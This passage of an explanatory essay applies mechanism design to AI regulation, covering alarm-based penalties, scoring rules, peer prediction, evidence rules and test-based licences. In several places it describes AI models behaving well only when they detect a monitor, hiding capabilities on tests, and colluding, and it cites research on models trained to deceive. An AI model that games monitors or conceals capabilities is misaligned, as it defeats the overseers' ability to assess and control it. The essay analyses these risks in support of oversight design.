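Suppose the court can collect at most 90. For a safe developer to pay nothing on average, the contract must then pay it 10 if there is no alarm. A dangerous developer that takes this contract pays 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 10 = 50. It will not report D if that costs more than 50, so the regulator can charge it only half of what the payment rule prescribes, even though the court could collect 90 from it. In general, if C is the most the court can collect, the largest charge on a dangerous developer is

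C × (p_D − p_S) / (1 − p_S),

where p_S and p_D are the probabilities of an alarm in the two states.

The regulator can charge a dangerous developer more for lying, but this also raises what a safe developer pays. Suppose a developer that reports S pays 40 without an alarm and 90 with one. Lying then costs a dangerous developer 70 on average, but a safe developer now pays 45 on average. Each extra 1 charged to the dangerous developer, on average, adds 2.25 to the safe developer's average payment.

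Subsidies can restore the incentive to take care. In the earlier example, precautions costing 20 raised the chance of a safe system from 60 to 90 per cent. They are worth taking only if a dangerous system costs the developer at least 67 more than a safe one, so a difference of 50 is too small. If the regulator instead pays 50 when there is no alarm and charges 90 when there is one, the developer of a safe system receives 36 on average and the developer of a dangerous one pays 34, a large enough difference of 70. But the scheme costs the regulator an average of 29 for each careful developer, and it would reward firms for releasing harmless systems that nobody wants.

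Danau and Vinella consider a buyer who faces a similar limit on the seller's losses. If the limit is too tight for penalties alone to keep the seller honest, the buyer changes how much the seller produces. The regulator could likewise combine a smaller penalty with access for inspectors, though this would somewhat burden safe developers.

Limited liability matters most when the signal is weak. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) explains that, in theory, even an arbitrarily small correlation between private information and the signal is typically enough. But if the alarm sounded in D with probability 11 per cent instead of 60, the formula would give a reward of 1,000 and a penalty of 9,000, so the regulator would need to be able to collect 9 billion dollars to enforce a charge of 100 million.

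### Risk aversion and mistaken probabilities

*Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports a proof by Robert that full extraction also fails if the parties are risk-averse. A safe developer with assets of 200 and logarithmic utility would find the gamble between receiving 20 and paying 180 as bad as a certain loss of about 27. The regulator can compensate for this by raising the reward to about 30 and lowering the penalty to about 143. A safe developer is then as well off as if it had paid nothing, and a dangerous one is again indifferent between the gamble and paying 100, but the regulator pays each safe developer 12.5 on average.

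For a developer with assets of 2,000, the same compensation costs the regulator less than 1. Risk aversion is therefore a minor problem for the largest AI companies when payments are this size, but it would matter if the payments were a large share of their assets.

The regulator also needs to know how often the alarm sounds in each state. If the true probability in D is 50 per cent, lying costs 80 on average under the original schedule, so dangerous developers report S. If the true probability in S is 15 per cent, safe developers pay 10 on average.

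Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, study a designer who knows only a range for each probability. Suppose the alarm sounds with probability between 8 and 12 per cent in S and between 50 and 70 per cent in D. A reward of 32 and a penalty of 232 then deter lying at every probability in these ranges, and no safe developer pays more than a trivial amount on average. If the true probability in S is 10 per cent, the regulator overpays a safe developer by about 6. Lopomo and colleagues show that full extraction is still possible when such uncertainty is small but fails when it is large enough. If the ranges overlap enough, the designer may have to offer everyone the same contract.

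*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a seller who doesn't know the exact probabilities can use a fairly small number of samples instead. For AI, each sample would be a past system whose safety state eventually became known. Few such systems exist, and they may be a poor guide to a new model.

### Developers who are unsure of the state

So far, the developer in the alarm scheme has known the state. Suppose instead that it believes the state is D with probability q. A contract that costs c_S on average in S and c_D in D then has an expected cost of (1 − q)c_S + qc_D, which is linear in q. The developer chooses the contract with the lowest expected cost at its q, so its expected payment is concave in q, meaning that the curve can bend downwards but never upwards.

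If a developer certain of safety pays 0 and one certain of danger pays 100, a developer that puts the chance of danger at q must pay at least 100q on average. The original alarm contract charges exactly that, so a developer that puts the chance at 30 per cent pays 30 on average, which seems reasonable. But the regulator cannot exempt developers that put the chance below 30 per cent and charge the others 100, because those just above the threshold would understate that chance to avoid paying.

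A more detailed alarm would not help if it depended only on whether the system was safe. Crémer and McLean's result requires convex independence, which means that no type's probabilities for the alarm's readings are a weighted average of other types'. With an alarm that depends only on safety, an unsure developer's probabilities are always a weighted average of those of a developer sure the system is safe and one sure it is unsafe. For the result to apply, the alarm would also have to reflect the developer's own evidence, such as its test records.

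The scheme also does not distinguish between two systems that are equally likely to set off the alarm, even if one would do ten times as much harm. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, attribute the success of full extraction to the assumption that a party's beliefs about the signal reveal everything else that matters about that party. Lopomo and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether this assumption typically holds, and the answer depends on how "typically" is defined mathematically.

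### Tampering with the signal

If a developer can influence the alarm, large penalties give it a reason to. Under the original schedule, lowering the probability of an alarm by one percentage point is worth 2 million dollars to a developer that has reported S. The developer could do this by making the system safer, or just by making the monitor less sensitive.

Suppose a dangerous developer can spend 30 to cut the probability of an alarm from 60 to 20 per cent without making the system safer. If it then reports S, it pays 0.2 × 180 − 0.8 × 20 = 20 on average. With the 30 for tampering, the lie costs 50, which is less than the 100 it would otherwise pay. A reward of 70 and a penalty of 630 would deter this lie. But if the developer could cut the probability of an alarm to the 10 per cent expected of a safe system, no penalty would be large enough to deter it.

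Even without the developer's help, a dangerous model could set off the alarm no more often than a safe one by behaving well whenever it detects the monitor. An honest developer could then report S in good faith and usually receive 20. A signal is useful only if neither the developer nor the model can easily imitate the safe state, so evidence that nobody can fake would be more valuable than an ordinary alarm.

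### Several parties with private information

A second party's report can replace the alarm, as in Crémer and McLean's auctions. Suppose the auditor runs a private test that gives a bad result with probability 10 per cent in S and 60 per cent in D. The court could apply the same schedule of 20 and 180 to the auditor's report. But the auditor now needs a reason to report a bad result, and the problem of multiple equilibria returns. If the auditor always reports a good result, the developer always reports S and receives 20.

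The revelation principle preserves the good equilibrium but does not exclude bad ones, so it does not solve this problem. *Implementation with Incomplete Information in Exchange Economies* (Srivastava and Palfrey, 1989) gives an example of a rule that can be fully implemented only if the parties report more than their private information. Every equivalent mechanism in which they report only that information has several equilibrium outcomes.

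Full implementation requires a condition called Bayesian monotonicity, which adapts Maskin's condition to parties with private information. A deception is a plan that tells each party what to report for each thing it might know. For every deception that would lead to a wrong outcome, there must be an objection that some party would want to raise if the others were following the deception, but would not want to raise if the others were honest, whatever it knew.

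Suppose the developer knows the state and always reports S. The prior chance of danger is 10 per cent, and an incident occurs with probability 1 per cent in S and 20 per cent in D. An auditor who knows about the deception and sees a bad test result raises the chance of danger to 40 per cent, which makes the chance of an incident 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6 per cent. When the developer reports S, the auditor can take a contract that costs 3 now and pays 50 if an incident occurs. Its expected value to this auditor is 0.086 × 50 − 3 = 1.3. If the developer is honest, a report of S means the system is safe, so the contract is worth 0.01 × 50 − 3 = −2.5 whatever the auditor's test showed.

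The contract therefore exposes this deception even though the auditor does not know the state. The test agent only has to find the claim doubtful enough, whereas in Maskin's setting it had to know that the claim was false. A full mechanism would need a similar objection to every other harmful deception, including those in which the auditor also lies.

*Bayesian Implementation* (Jackson, 1991) gives the general result for three or more parties in economic settings, where at least two parties always want a different outcome. In these settings, a rule is fully implementable if and only if it satisfies incentive compatibility, Bayesian monotonicity and a technical condition called closure. *A Note on Jackson's Theorems in Bayesian Implementation* (Saglam, 1997) shows that closure holds if the states that can occur are suitably connected. To use Jackson's theorem, the regulator would have to add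 a third party, such as an insurer, to the developer and the auditor.

The reports also serve as a check only if each party keeps its private information from the others. A developer that learns the auditor's test result before reporting can claim S whenever the result is good, and receive 20 even if its system is dangerous. Lopomo and colleagues list collusion among the reasons full extraction fails, and an auditor paid by the developer may find it easy to share a result.

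## Paying for reports on a state that nobody will observe

Every scheme so far has relied on somebody who knows whether the system is safe, or on a public event, such as an alarm, that is more likely when the system is dangerous. For some AI systems, neither may exist. A developer may replace a model after a few months without anyone learning whether it was dangerous. The court then has only the opinions of people who have tested the model.

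Suppose the prior chance of danger is 10 per cent and two auditors each run a private test. A test gives a bad result with probability 10 per cent in the safe state S and 60 per cent in the dangerous state D, and the results are independent given the state. If both results are good, the auditors report the same thing in S as in D, so a payment can depend only on what they believe. If they report honestly, the regulator can charge the developer 100 times the chance of danger that their results imply.

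| Test results | Chance of danger | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 2% | 2 |
| One good, one bad | 23% | 23 |
| Both bad | 80% | 80 |

On average, a dangerous developer pays 40 and a safe one pays 7, whereas the payment rule prescribes 100 and 0. More auditors with independent tests would bring the average payments closer to the prescribed ones, but only if the tests do not all miss the same dangers.

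The auditors also need a reason to report honestly. A flat fee gives them no reason to lie, but no reason to test carefully either.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability it reported and what then happened. The rule is strictly proper if the forecaster expects to earn most by reporting exactly what it believes. An example is the quadratic rule. Let q be the reported probability of an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster receives 100 × [1 − (x − q)²], here in thousands of dollars. If it believes that the probability is p, it expects

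100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²],

which is highest at q = p. An auditor who puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent expects 79 if it says so, 75 if it reports 10 per cent and 70 if it reports zero.

The rule requires x, so the regulator cannot use it if nobody ever learns the state, but learning it occasionally is enough. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a small chance of verification preserves the incentive if the payments are increased to compensate.

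But the chance of verification must not depend on the state. Suppose only an accident reveals the state, with probability 20 per cent in D and 1 per cent in S. An auditor who thinks D has a 30 per cent chance then does best to report 90 per cent, because the score counts only after an accident, and accidents are much more likely in D. If the event that reveals the danger would also make the payment worthless, the auditor does best to understate the danger. Lehmann gives the example of a forecaster who will be paid only if the firm survives, and therefore reports no risk of bankruptcy.

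### Scoring one auditor against another

Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with another person's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed it for product reviews and similar ratings. Each rater reports only what they observed. The organiser uses that report to calculate the probability of each possible report from a second rater, then applies a proper scoring rule to compare this forecast with the second rater's actual report.

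In the example, an auditor with a bad result puts the chance of danger at 40 per cent, so it expects the other auditor to have a bad result with probability 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 per cent. An auditor with a good result puts that probability at 12 per cent. The court therefore treats a report of "dangerous" as a 30 per cent forecast that the other auditor will say "dangerous", and a report of "safe" as a 12 per cent forecast of the same. Under the quadratic rule, an auditor earns the following amounts, in thousands of dollars.

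| | Other reports "safe" | Other reports "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor reports "safe"** | 98.5 | 23.2 |
| **Auditor reports "dangerous"** | 91.0 | 51.0 |

Suppose one auditor is honest. After getting a bad result, the other expects 0.3 × 51.0 + 0.7 × 91.0 = 79.0 from reporting "dangerous" and 75.9 from reporting "safe". After getting a good result, it expects 89.2 from "safe" and 86.1 from "dangerous". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium.

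A simple reward for agreement would not make auditors report honestly. An auditor that gets a bad result still thinks the other's result was probably good, so it would say "safe" to match. Peer prediction avoids this problem because an auditor that reports "dangerous" loses little when the other says "safe".

Miller and colleagues prove that such payments exist whenever different observations lead a rater to expect different reports from others. They call this condition stochastic relevance.

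But if the other auditor always says "safe", an auditor earns 98.5 by saying "safe" and 91.0 by saying "dangerous", whatever its test showed. Always saying "safe" is therefore an equilibrium too. Each auditor earns 98.5 in it, compared with an average of 87.6 for honesty, and saves the cost of testing. Always saying "dangerous" is a third equilibrium, in which each auditor earns 51.0.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) finds all the equilibria of peer prediction with two possible observations, and there are always between seven and nine. The example has seven, and the auditors randomise in four of them.

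### Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the regulator to know the prior chance of danger and how reliable the tests are. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a method that works without this knowledge. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Respondents also earn a score for how accurate their predictions are.

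Suppose many auditors test a dangerous system. About 60 per cent get a bad result and report "dangerous". Those with bad results predict that 30 per cent of auditors will report "dangerous", and the others predict 12 per cent. The geometric mean of the predictions is 21 per cent, so the answer "dangerous" scores ln(0.60/0.21) = 1.05. For a safe system, 10 per cent report "dangerous" and the geometric mean of the predictions is 13.5 per cent, so the same answer scores −0.30.

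An auditor with a bad result thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. It therefore expects 0.4 × 1.05 − 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.24 from reporting "dangerous" and, by the same calculation, −0.23 from reporting "safe". So it reports the bad result even though it expects to be in the minority.

The original method needs many respondents, though later versions work with two or three. All respondents must also share the same prior, but Lehmann notes that surveys often find very different priors.

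Most experiments on the method do not really test it, because the researchers simply tell respondents that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it does work. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77 per cent of their earnings when nothing depended on the answer, but 47 per cent when told that honesty would earn them the most. People who actually had to donate gave 44 per cent. An auditing firm with millions at stake would probably check the researchers' claim, and would find that honesty earns the most only if the other firms are honest too.

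### Removing false agreements or outpaying them

No scheme of this kind can remove every uninformative equilibrium. Suppose the auditors care only about their pay, each chooses from finitely many messages, and the court sees only those messages. If nobody had run a test, the auditors' game would still have a Nash equilibrium, perhaps with randomising, because every finite game has one. The same strategies remain an equilibrium when each auditor learns its test result, because if the others ignore their results, an auditor's own result does not help it predict their messages, and it can ignore its result too. The developer's charge in this equilibrium does not depend on the test results.

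These schemes can therefore achieve only partial implementation. This argument fails if the court can use claims that pay out if an incident occurs, because an auditor with a bad result values such a claim more than an auditor with a good result does, whatever the others report.

Economists have nevertheless tried to make the false agreements less attractive. According to Kong and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings designed payments that, in most situations, make honesty the only equilibrium where everybody follows the same rule and nobody randomises, though other kinds of equilibria remain.

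Kong and colleagues instead try to make honest reporting the equilibrium that pays the most. They choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on what people observed. They then fine each person whenever all the others give the same report. Nobody can affect their own fine, so the fines leave the equilibria unchanged but make it unprofitable for everyone to always say "safe".

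The scheme needs many people so that honest ones rarely incur the fine. With three auditors in the example, an honest auditor would find that the other two agree 79 per cent of the time, but with 30 auditors, the other 29 would all agree only about 4 per cent of the time. Kong and colleagues calculate that no more than 30 people are needed even in a fairly unfavourable case of their own, and note that the aim is impossible with two.

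In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove that if the organiser does not know the prior, no mechanism can guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than swapping the labels. In such a swap, everyone says "safe" after a bad result and "dangerous" after a good one. They do construct a mechanism in which honesty pays as much as any such swap and strictly more than every other equilibrium where everyone follows the same rule. Swapping labels seems a minor danger because it takes a lot of coordination, unlike always saying "safe", which takes almost none.

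### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters report one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Each of the others is paid for moving the forecast closer to the final one. If r is the final forecast and a forecaster moves the probability from q₀ to q₁, it earns

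r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

An auditor who raises the forecast from 10 to 40 per cent earns 1.03 if the final forecast is 80 per cent, and loses 0.37 if it is 2 per cent.

The final forecast can be used in place of the truth because the final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast. But an early forecaster may want to exaggerate, since it earns more if the final forecast is confident and agrees with its own. The k forecasters in between add enough new information to make the early forecast's influence on the final one negligible.

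Srinivasan and colleagues assume that:

- the forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, and all of them know this;
- they share a prior;
- each possible observation leads to a different belief;
- the observations are independent given the truth;
- every forecaster's information is worth at least some minimum, and no single observation is close to conclusive.

If k is large enough, honest reporting is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every forecaster draws sensible conclusions from the earlier forecasts and would lose by deviating. Uninformative equilibria still exist, but forecasters earn nothing in them because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

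For the auditors' test in the example, the formula gives k = 23 forecasters. Fewer might be enough, since the formula is only a sufficient condition, but it is hard to imagine even ten independent teams with deep access to an unreleased model. The teams' errors may also not be independent. If the teams use similar tests and an unsafe model recognises them, every team will see good behaviour and the market will settle on "safe" with high confidence. The market will then reward the teams for reports that are honest but wrong.

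### Experiments

Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their market, and called such tests the most important next step. There is better evidence for a related method called reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast. Lehmann describes a 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people answered ten forecasting questions whose answers later became known. Some received a flat fee, some were paid by a proper scoring rule applied to the outcome, and the rest were paid by a score against the forecasts of a separate team with an excellent record.

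Participants scored against the expert team's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those paid a flat fee. Compared with those scored against the outcome, they spent as much time, consulted as many sources, and were slightly but not significantly less accurate. This is encouraging, but the participants had good reason to treat the expert team's forecasts as nearly the truth. Two auditors of similar skill would have less reason to trust each other's reports that much.

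The result was much worse in a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, where people played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honesty, while a control group with fixed pay was more honest. Repetition made coordination easy and honest reporting took no effort, so the design favoured fixed pay. Lehmann concludes from the whole literature that nobody should yet use these mechanisms in policy or business.

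### Unlimited rewards for AI systems

The most general positive result concerns AI systems that report on one another. Bergemann and colleagues let each system have private preferences, abilities and beliefs about the others. They show that a designer can obtain any feasible behaviour as an equilibrium if systems of different types hold different beliefs about the others and rewards are free and unbounded.

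In the example, a state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both systems have type H in state 1, but in state 0 one of them, chosen at random, has type L. The designer wants both to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each system always prefers action 1. A system of type H thinks the other is H with probability two-thirds, and a system of type L is certain that the other is H.

The designer asks each system to report its type. Each report implies a belief about the other system's type, which the designer scores against the other system's report. Under the quadratic score, type H expects 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying, and type L expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying, so either type expects to lose 2/9 by lying. The designer also subtracts whatever a system gains from action 1 and gives an infinitely bad reward for any action other than the intended one.

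In general, let δ be the smallest loss in score from a lie, and let M be the most a lie could otherwise gain. Multiplying the scores by M/δ or more makes honesty optimal if the others are honest. Bad equilibria can remain. In the example, if one system always reports H and the other always reports L, neither gains by changing its report, and both take action 0 even in state 1.

Free rewards are plausible in training, where a reward is a number the developer can multiply at will. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2026), in which training on peer scores restored most of the accuracy that language models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive.

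### When the reporters are firms

The court and the auditors have limited money. In the two-auditor example, a lie costs an auditor 3.1 on average, while the auditor's best and worst payments differ by 75.3. Suppose an auditor would lose 5 million dollars of future work by reporting "dangerous". To outweigh that loss, the court would have to scale up the payments until the best and worst differed by about 121 million dollars. The court could subtract a constant so that payments averaged zero, but the auditor would then need to be able to pay very large sums if the other auditor happened to contradict an honest report.

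Getting the auditors to run the test is even harder. If the other auditor is honest, an auditor that skips the test and reports "safe" expects a payment of 87.2, only 0.47 less than if it tests and reports honestly. If the test costs 50,000 dollars, the payments have to be 107 times as large to make testing worthwhile, with a gap of about 8 million dollars between the highest and lowest.

The court could compensate the auditor for lost work if it knew how much was at stake, but firms usually keep this private. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) shows that a private stake can cause problems even when the state later becomes public. It considers one expert who reports a probability and cares about the decision that follows. If two different stakes, however close, are possible at every belief, a mechanism that elicits only the belief can guarantee honesty only if the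 decision does not depend on the report. Eliciting the stake as well allows the decision to depend on the report, but the principal may have to pay the expert extra for honesty.

Private stakes also undermine the condition that different types hold different beliefs. Two auditing firms with the same test result may expect the same report from a third firm, even if only one of them depends on the developer for half its income, so the regulator cannot use a score based on that report to distinguish them. The regulator would also need to know what each type of firm believes.

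Finally, few firms can test a frontier model, so the same ones would meet repeatedly and could learn to coordinate, as players did in Gao's experiment. Designers of online games prevent this by matching strangers at random. Random matching would offer little protection with three or four auditing firms, because they could all agree to report "safe".

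## Evidence from audits and evaluations

Auditors can all agree to report "safe" because anyone can send that message in any state. By contrast, someone who holds hard evidence, such as an authenticated log of a serious failure in testing, can withhold it but not fabricate it. If such a log exists only when the system is dangerous (D), the parties can present it in D but not when the system is safe (S).

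This is enough to avoid the limit on payments in money alone. Even if preferences are the same in both states, the possible messages differ, so the court is no longer running the same game in both.

### Evidence that only the developer holds

Suppose only the developer knows whether its AI is safe, and the payment rule is that a dangerous developer pays 100 and a safe one pays nothing. If a safe developer can obtain a proof of safety that a dangerous one cannot, the court can implement the rule by charging every developer 100 unless it produces the proof. But if the only evidence is a failure log that only a dangerous developer has, no mechanism can implement the rule. A dangerous developer can hide the log and send the same messages as a safe one, so it never has to pay more than a safe one would.

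Tests of AI systems mostly produce the less useful kind of evidence, because they can prove that a model failed but not that it will never fail.

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies the general problem, in which the claims a party can make depend on the truth. Let M(θ) be the set of states that a party can get away with claiming when the true state is θ. In ordinary screening, M(θ) contains every state. Green and Laffont worked out when the revelation principle holds, meaning that a designer need only consider mechanisms in which the party tells the truth. Their condition is that if θ′ is in M(θ) and θ″ is in M(θ′), then θ″ is also in M(θ). In other words, a party that can claim a false state can also make every claim it could make if that state were true.

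An example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a system may be safe, borderline or dangerous, and a developer can make it look at most one grade safer than it is. The regulator wants to charge 100 for dangerous systems only. If it charges only developers that admit to danger, dangerous developers will claim to be borderline. It can instead charge 100 to every developer that does not claim to be safe. Borderline developers then falsely claim to be safe and pay nothing, while dangerous ones cannot make that claim and pay 100. These are the intended payments, and no mechanism with honest reports could produce them. *Implementation with partial verification* (Nirvikar Singh and Donald Wittman, 2001) argues that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive, and therefore also considers mechanisms in which the parties need not be truthful.

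### Evidence when two parties know the state

A failure log held by the developer becomes useful if an auditor also knows the state, even if the auditor has no evidence of its own. Suppose the auditor reports S or D, and at the same time the developer shows either the log or nothing. The table lists the developer's payoff first.

| | Auditor reports S | Auditor reports D |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer shows nothing** | 0, 0 | −150, −10 |
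| **Developer shows the log** | 5, −10 | −100, 0 |

In S there is no log, so only the top row is available. The auditor reports S to avoid losing 10, and the developer pays nothing. In D, whatever the auditor reports, the developer does better by showing the log. The auditor expects this and reports D, so the developer pays 100. Each state therefore has only one equilibrium, and in D the developer discloses the evidence against itself.

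The scheme is still open to bribery, because the two parties could together save 100 by hiding the log and reporting S. It is also harsh on a safe developer whose auditor mistakenly reports D, because that developer pays 150 and has no evidence to offer in its defence.

Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, prove that if each party can show all its evidence at once, a court can fully implement a rule, whatever the parties' preferences, if and only if the rule is measurable. A rule is measurable if, whenever it prescribes different outcomes in two states, at least one party has different evidence in those states. They model each piece of evidence as the set of states in which its holder could have it, so showing the evidence rules out every other state. The result holds with as few as two parties, even if they randomise.

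In the mechanism, each party names a state and submits one piece of evidence, and fines deter the possible lies in turn. Suppose the system is dangerous and only the developer has the log that shows this. An auditor who claims the system is safe would have to pay the developer for refuting the claim, so the auditor says it is dangerous. The developer then shows the log, because it faces a fine that grows with the number of states its evidence leaves open. If it still claims the system is safe, it pays a further fine because its claim and the auditor's imply that the developer should have different evidence. When the system is safe, anyone who claims it is dangerous pays a fine because the log that should support the claim is missing.

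These fines must exceed anything the parties could gain from a different outcome. But with three or more parties, the fines can be as small as the court likes if it can also randomise. The result also holds when evidence is costly to present, as long as the court knows an upper limit on the cost.

If a party cannot show all its evidence at once, for example because a hearing is short, the court needs a stronger condition, from Kartik and Tercieux (2012), *Implementation with evidence*. As Banerjee and colleagues restate it for parties whose preferences never change, each state must be distinguishable from the states in which the rule prescribes something else. This means that either someone can refute the state when one of those other states is true, or someone can refute all of those others with a single piece of evidence when the state is true.

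If preferences change between states, the court needs evidence only for pairs of states that violate Maskin monotonicity, because it can use a test contract to distinguish the states in any other pair. When the court can order only payments, every pair of states with different payments violates the condition. To charge 0 in state S and 100 in state D, the court therefore needs someone to have evidence in one state that they lack in the other. If these are the only two states, one such piece of evidence is enough.

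Kartik and Tercieux also allow for evidence that is merely more expensive to produce in some states. Suppose a clean test report costs a developer 2 if its system is safe and 20 if it is dangerous, because the developer would then have to falsify data. A reward of 10 for the report is worth taking only in S, so the reward works like a test contract.

### Evidence and renegotiation

Evidence can also help when the parties are free to renegotiate, but only if the right party holds it. In the earlier example, the developer was to pay an investor 100 in D and nothing in S. If the two always renegotiate away any waste, one party's loss is the other's gain, and an extra option never hurts the party that has it. A log that only the developer holds is therefore useless, because the developer can still do at least as well in D as in S. If the investor holds the log, the contract can award the investor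 100 for showing it, which leaves nothing to renegotiate.

Banerjee and colleagues give the condition under which contracts between two parties can survive renegotiation whatever the parties' preferences. For each pair of states with different outcomes, either one party can refute each state when the other state is true, or both parties can refute the same one of the two states and neither can refute the other. A developer that gave its investor a copy of every failure log would meet the condition, since both could then refute S when the true state is D. This is a stronger argument for sharing test records than the hope that an investor will understand them, because the records also have to convince a court.

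### Capabilities that a system can conceal

When the AI system is itself the informed party, Bergemann and colleagues assume that it can hide a capability but cannot fake one. Solving a hard problem therefore proves that a system has the capability, while a low score may come from a weak system or from a strong one hiding its ability. If one system can pass for a second and the second for a third, the first can pass for the third. This is Green and Laffont's condition, so the revelation principle holds.

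In the model, a system's type includes what it can do, what it can learn about the world, and what it prefers. The system reports a type, receives a private signal, and then acts. The designer sets a reward for each combination of report and action. Two nested versions of cyclical monotonicity, the condition that Rochet used for ordinary screening, determine which behaviour these rewards can produce.

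The inner condition makes a system that has reported honestly do as instructed. Let L_t(s, s′) be what type t expects to lose, before rewards, if it receives signal s but takes the action that the designer intends for signal s′. A gain counts as a negative loss. For every cycle of signals s_1, …, s_K with s_{K+1} = s_1,

Σ_k L_t(s_k, s_{k+1}) ≥ 0.

The outer condition makes the system report honestly in the first place. Let G_t(t′) be what type t expects if it reports t′ and then takes whichever action suits it best under the rewards for that report. For every cycle of types in which each can pass for the next,

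Σ_k [G_{t_k}(t_k) − G_{t_k}(t_{k+1})] ≥ 0.

Because G_t(t′) accounts for the system's best action after a false report, this condition also deters systems from misreporting and then disobeying. The designer can implement the intended behaviour if the inner condition holds and some choice of rewards satisfies the outer condition.

One-way imitation makes the outer condition easier to satisfy. If a strong system can pass for a weak one but not the reverse, the two cannot form a cycle. When systems differ only in this way, large enough rewards for demonstrated capability make honesty worthwhile. But two systems with the same capabilities and different aims can each pass for the other, so they form a cycle. Capability tests therefore provide hard evidence of a system's capabilities but not of its aims.

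A designer that can set permissions but not rewards has fewer options. Suppose the right action is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the system sees this number but prefers to exceed it by a bias b. A designer that knew the bias would cap the system's actions at 1 − b or at the highest action the system can take, whichever is lower. The best cap is 0.7 for a system that can go up to 0.7 and has a bias of 0.1, but 0.6 for a stronger system that can go up to 0.9 and has a bias of 0.4. The stronger system would then prefer to pass for the weaker one to get the higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can implement a schedule of caps only if the cap never falls as demonstrated capability rises.

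This is awkward for a regulator that wants to restrict or charge a system because of what it can do, since whoever would suffer from revealing a dangerous capability can hide it, just as a developer can hide a failure log that only it holds. The results also cover only partial implementation. Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation, which might, for example, deter collusion between systems, to future work.

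### Licences that pay on test results

Most test results are inconclusive, because a good model may fail a test and a bad one may pass. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can question a model but not look inside it. A provider that wants to enter the market pays a fee C and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the provider may earn after each test result, up to a cap R. The provider knows how likely each result is (its evidence distribution) and enters if some licence would let it earn more than C on average. The regulator wants all compliant providers to enter and all others to stay out.

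A single threshold is easy to implement. Suppose a model must answer more than 75 per cent of questions correctly. The regulator can charge the provider a fee of 15, ask the model one random question, and pay the provider 20 if the answer is right. If the model's accuracy is p, the provider receives 20p on average, which exceeds the fee exactly when p is above 75 per cent. The regulator learns almost nothing about accuracy from one question, but the provider already knows the accuracy and will pay the fee only if it expects to profit.

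Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can write a menu with this property exactly when the evidence distributions of non-compliant providers form a closed, convex set. The set is convex if any random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the threshold is non-compliant.

Convexity is necessary because average earnings under a mixture are the average of the earnings under its parts. If neither of two providers can recover the fee from any licence, a provider whose evidence is a mixture of theirs cannot either. The providers that a menu keeps out therefore form a convex set, and a limit argument shows that the set is closed.

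Suppose the non-compliant set is closed and convex. For any compliant distribution Q, a standard theorem on separating convex sets guarantees that some score calculated from the evidence has a higher average under Q than under every non-compliant distribution. The regulator rescales this score into a licence whose average payment is at most C under every non-compliant distribution and more than C under Q. It offers one such licence for each compliant distribution.

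Regulators often require success on several tests, which usually violates convexity. For example, a regulator might set a threshold of 75 per cent on each of two tasks and draw each question from one of the tasks at random.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 95% | 60% | fails |
| **Model B** | 60% | 95% | fails |
| **A or B at random for each question** | 77.5% | 77.5% | passes |

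A provider that switches at random between A and B produces the same distribution of evidence as a single model that scores 77.5 per cent on both tasks. Any licence profitable for the single model must also be profitable for A or B alone. The regulator therefore has to admit a failing model or exclude a compliant one.

To be sure of excluding every failing model, the regulator must also exclude all mixtures of failing models. A model that scores 100 on one task and 75 on the other narrowly fails, so the regulator must reject every compliant model whose two scores add up to 175 or less, including one that scores 87 on both. Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing such a requirement with one that satisfies the theorem, such as a minimum weighted average of the scores. The regulator can enforce an average above 75, but A and B would both pass.

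The problem is smaller if the regulator can ensure that one fixed model answers a long series of questions. Suppose the licence pays 20 only if the model scores above 75 per cent on both tasks, with 1,000 questions on each. A model with a true accuracy of 77.5 per cent on both passes about 94 per cent of the time, so its provider earns 18.8 on average, more than the fee of 15. If true accuracy is 75 per cent or less on either task, the provider earns at most about 10 on average. Providers with compliant models very close to the threshold still stay out, but there are far fewer of them than before. A provider that switches between A and B from question to question would also earn 18.8 on average, so the regulator has to check that the model stays the same, which requires some access to the provider's computers.

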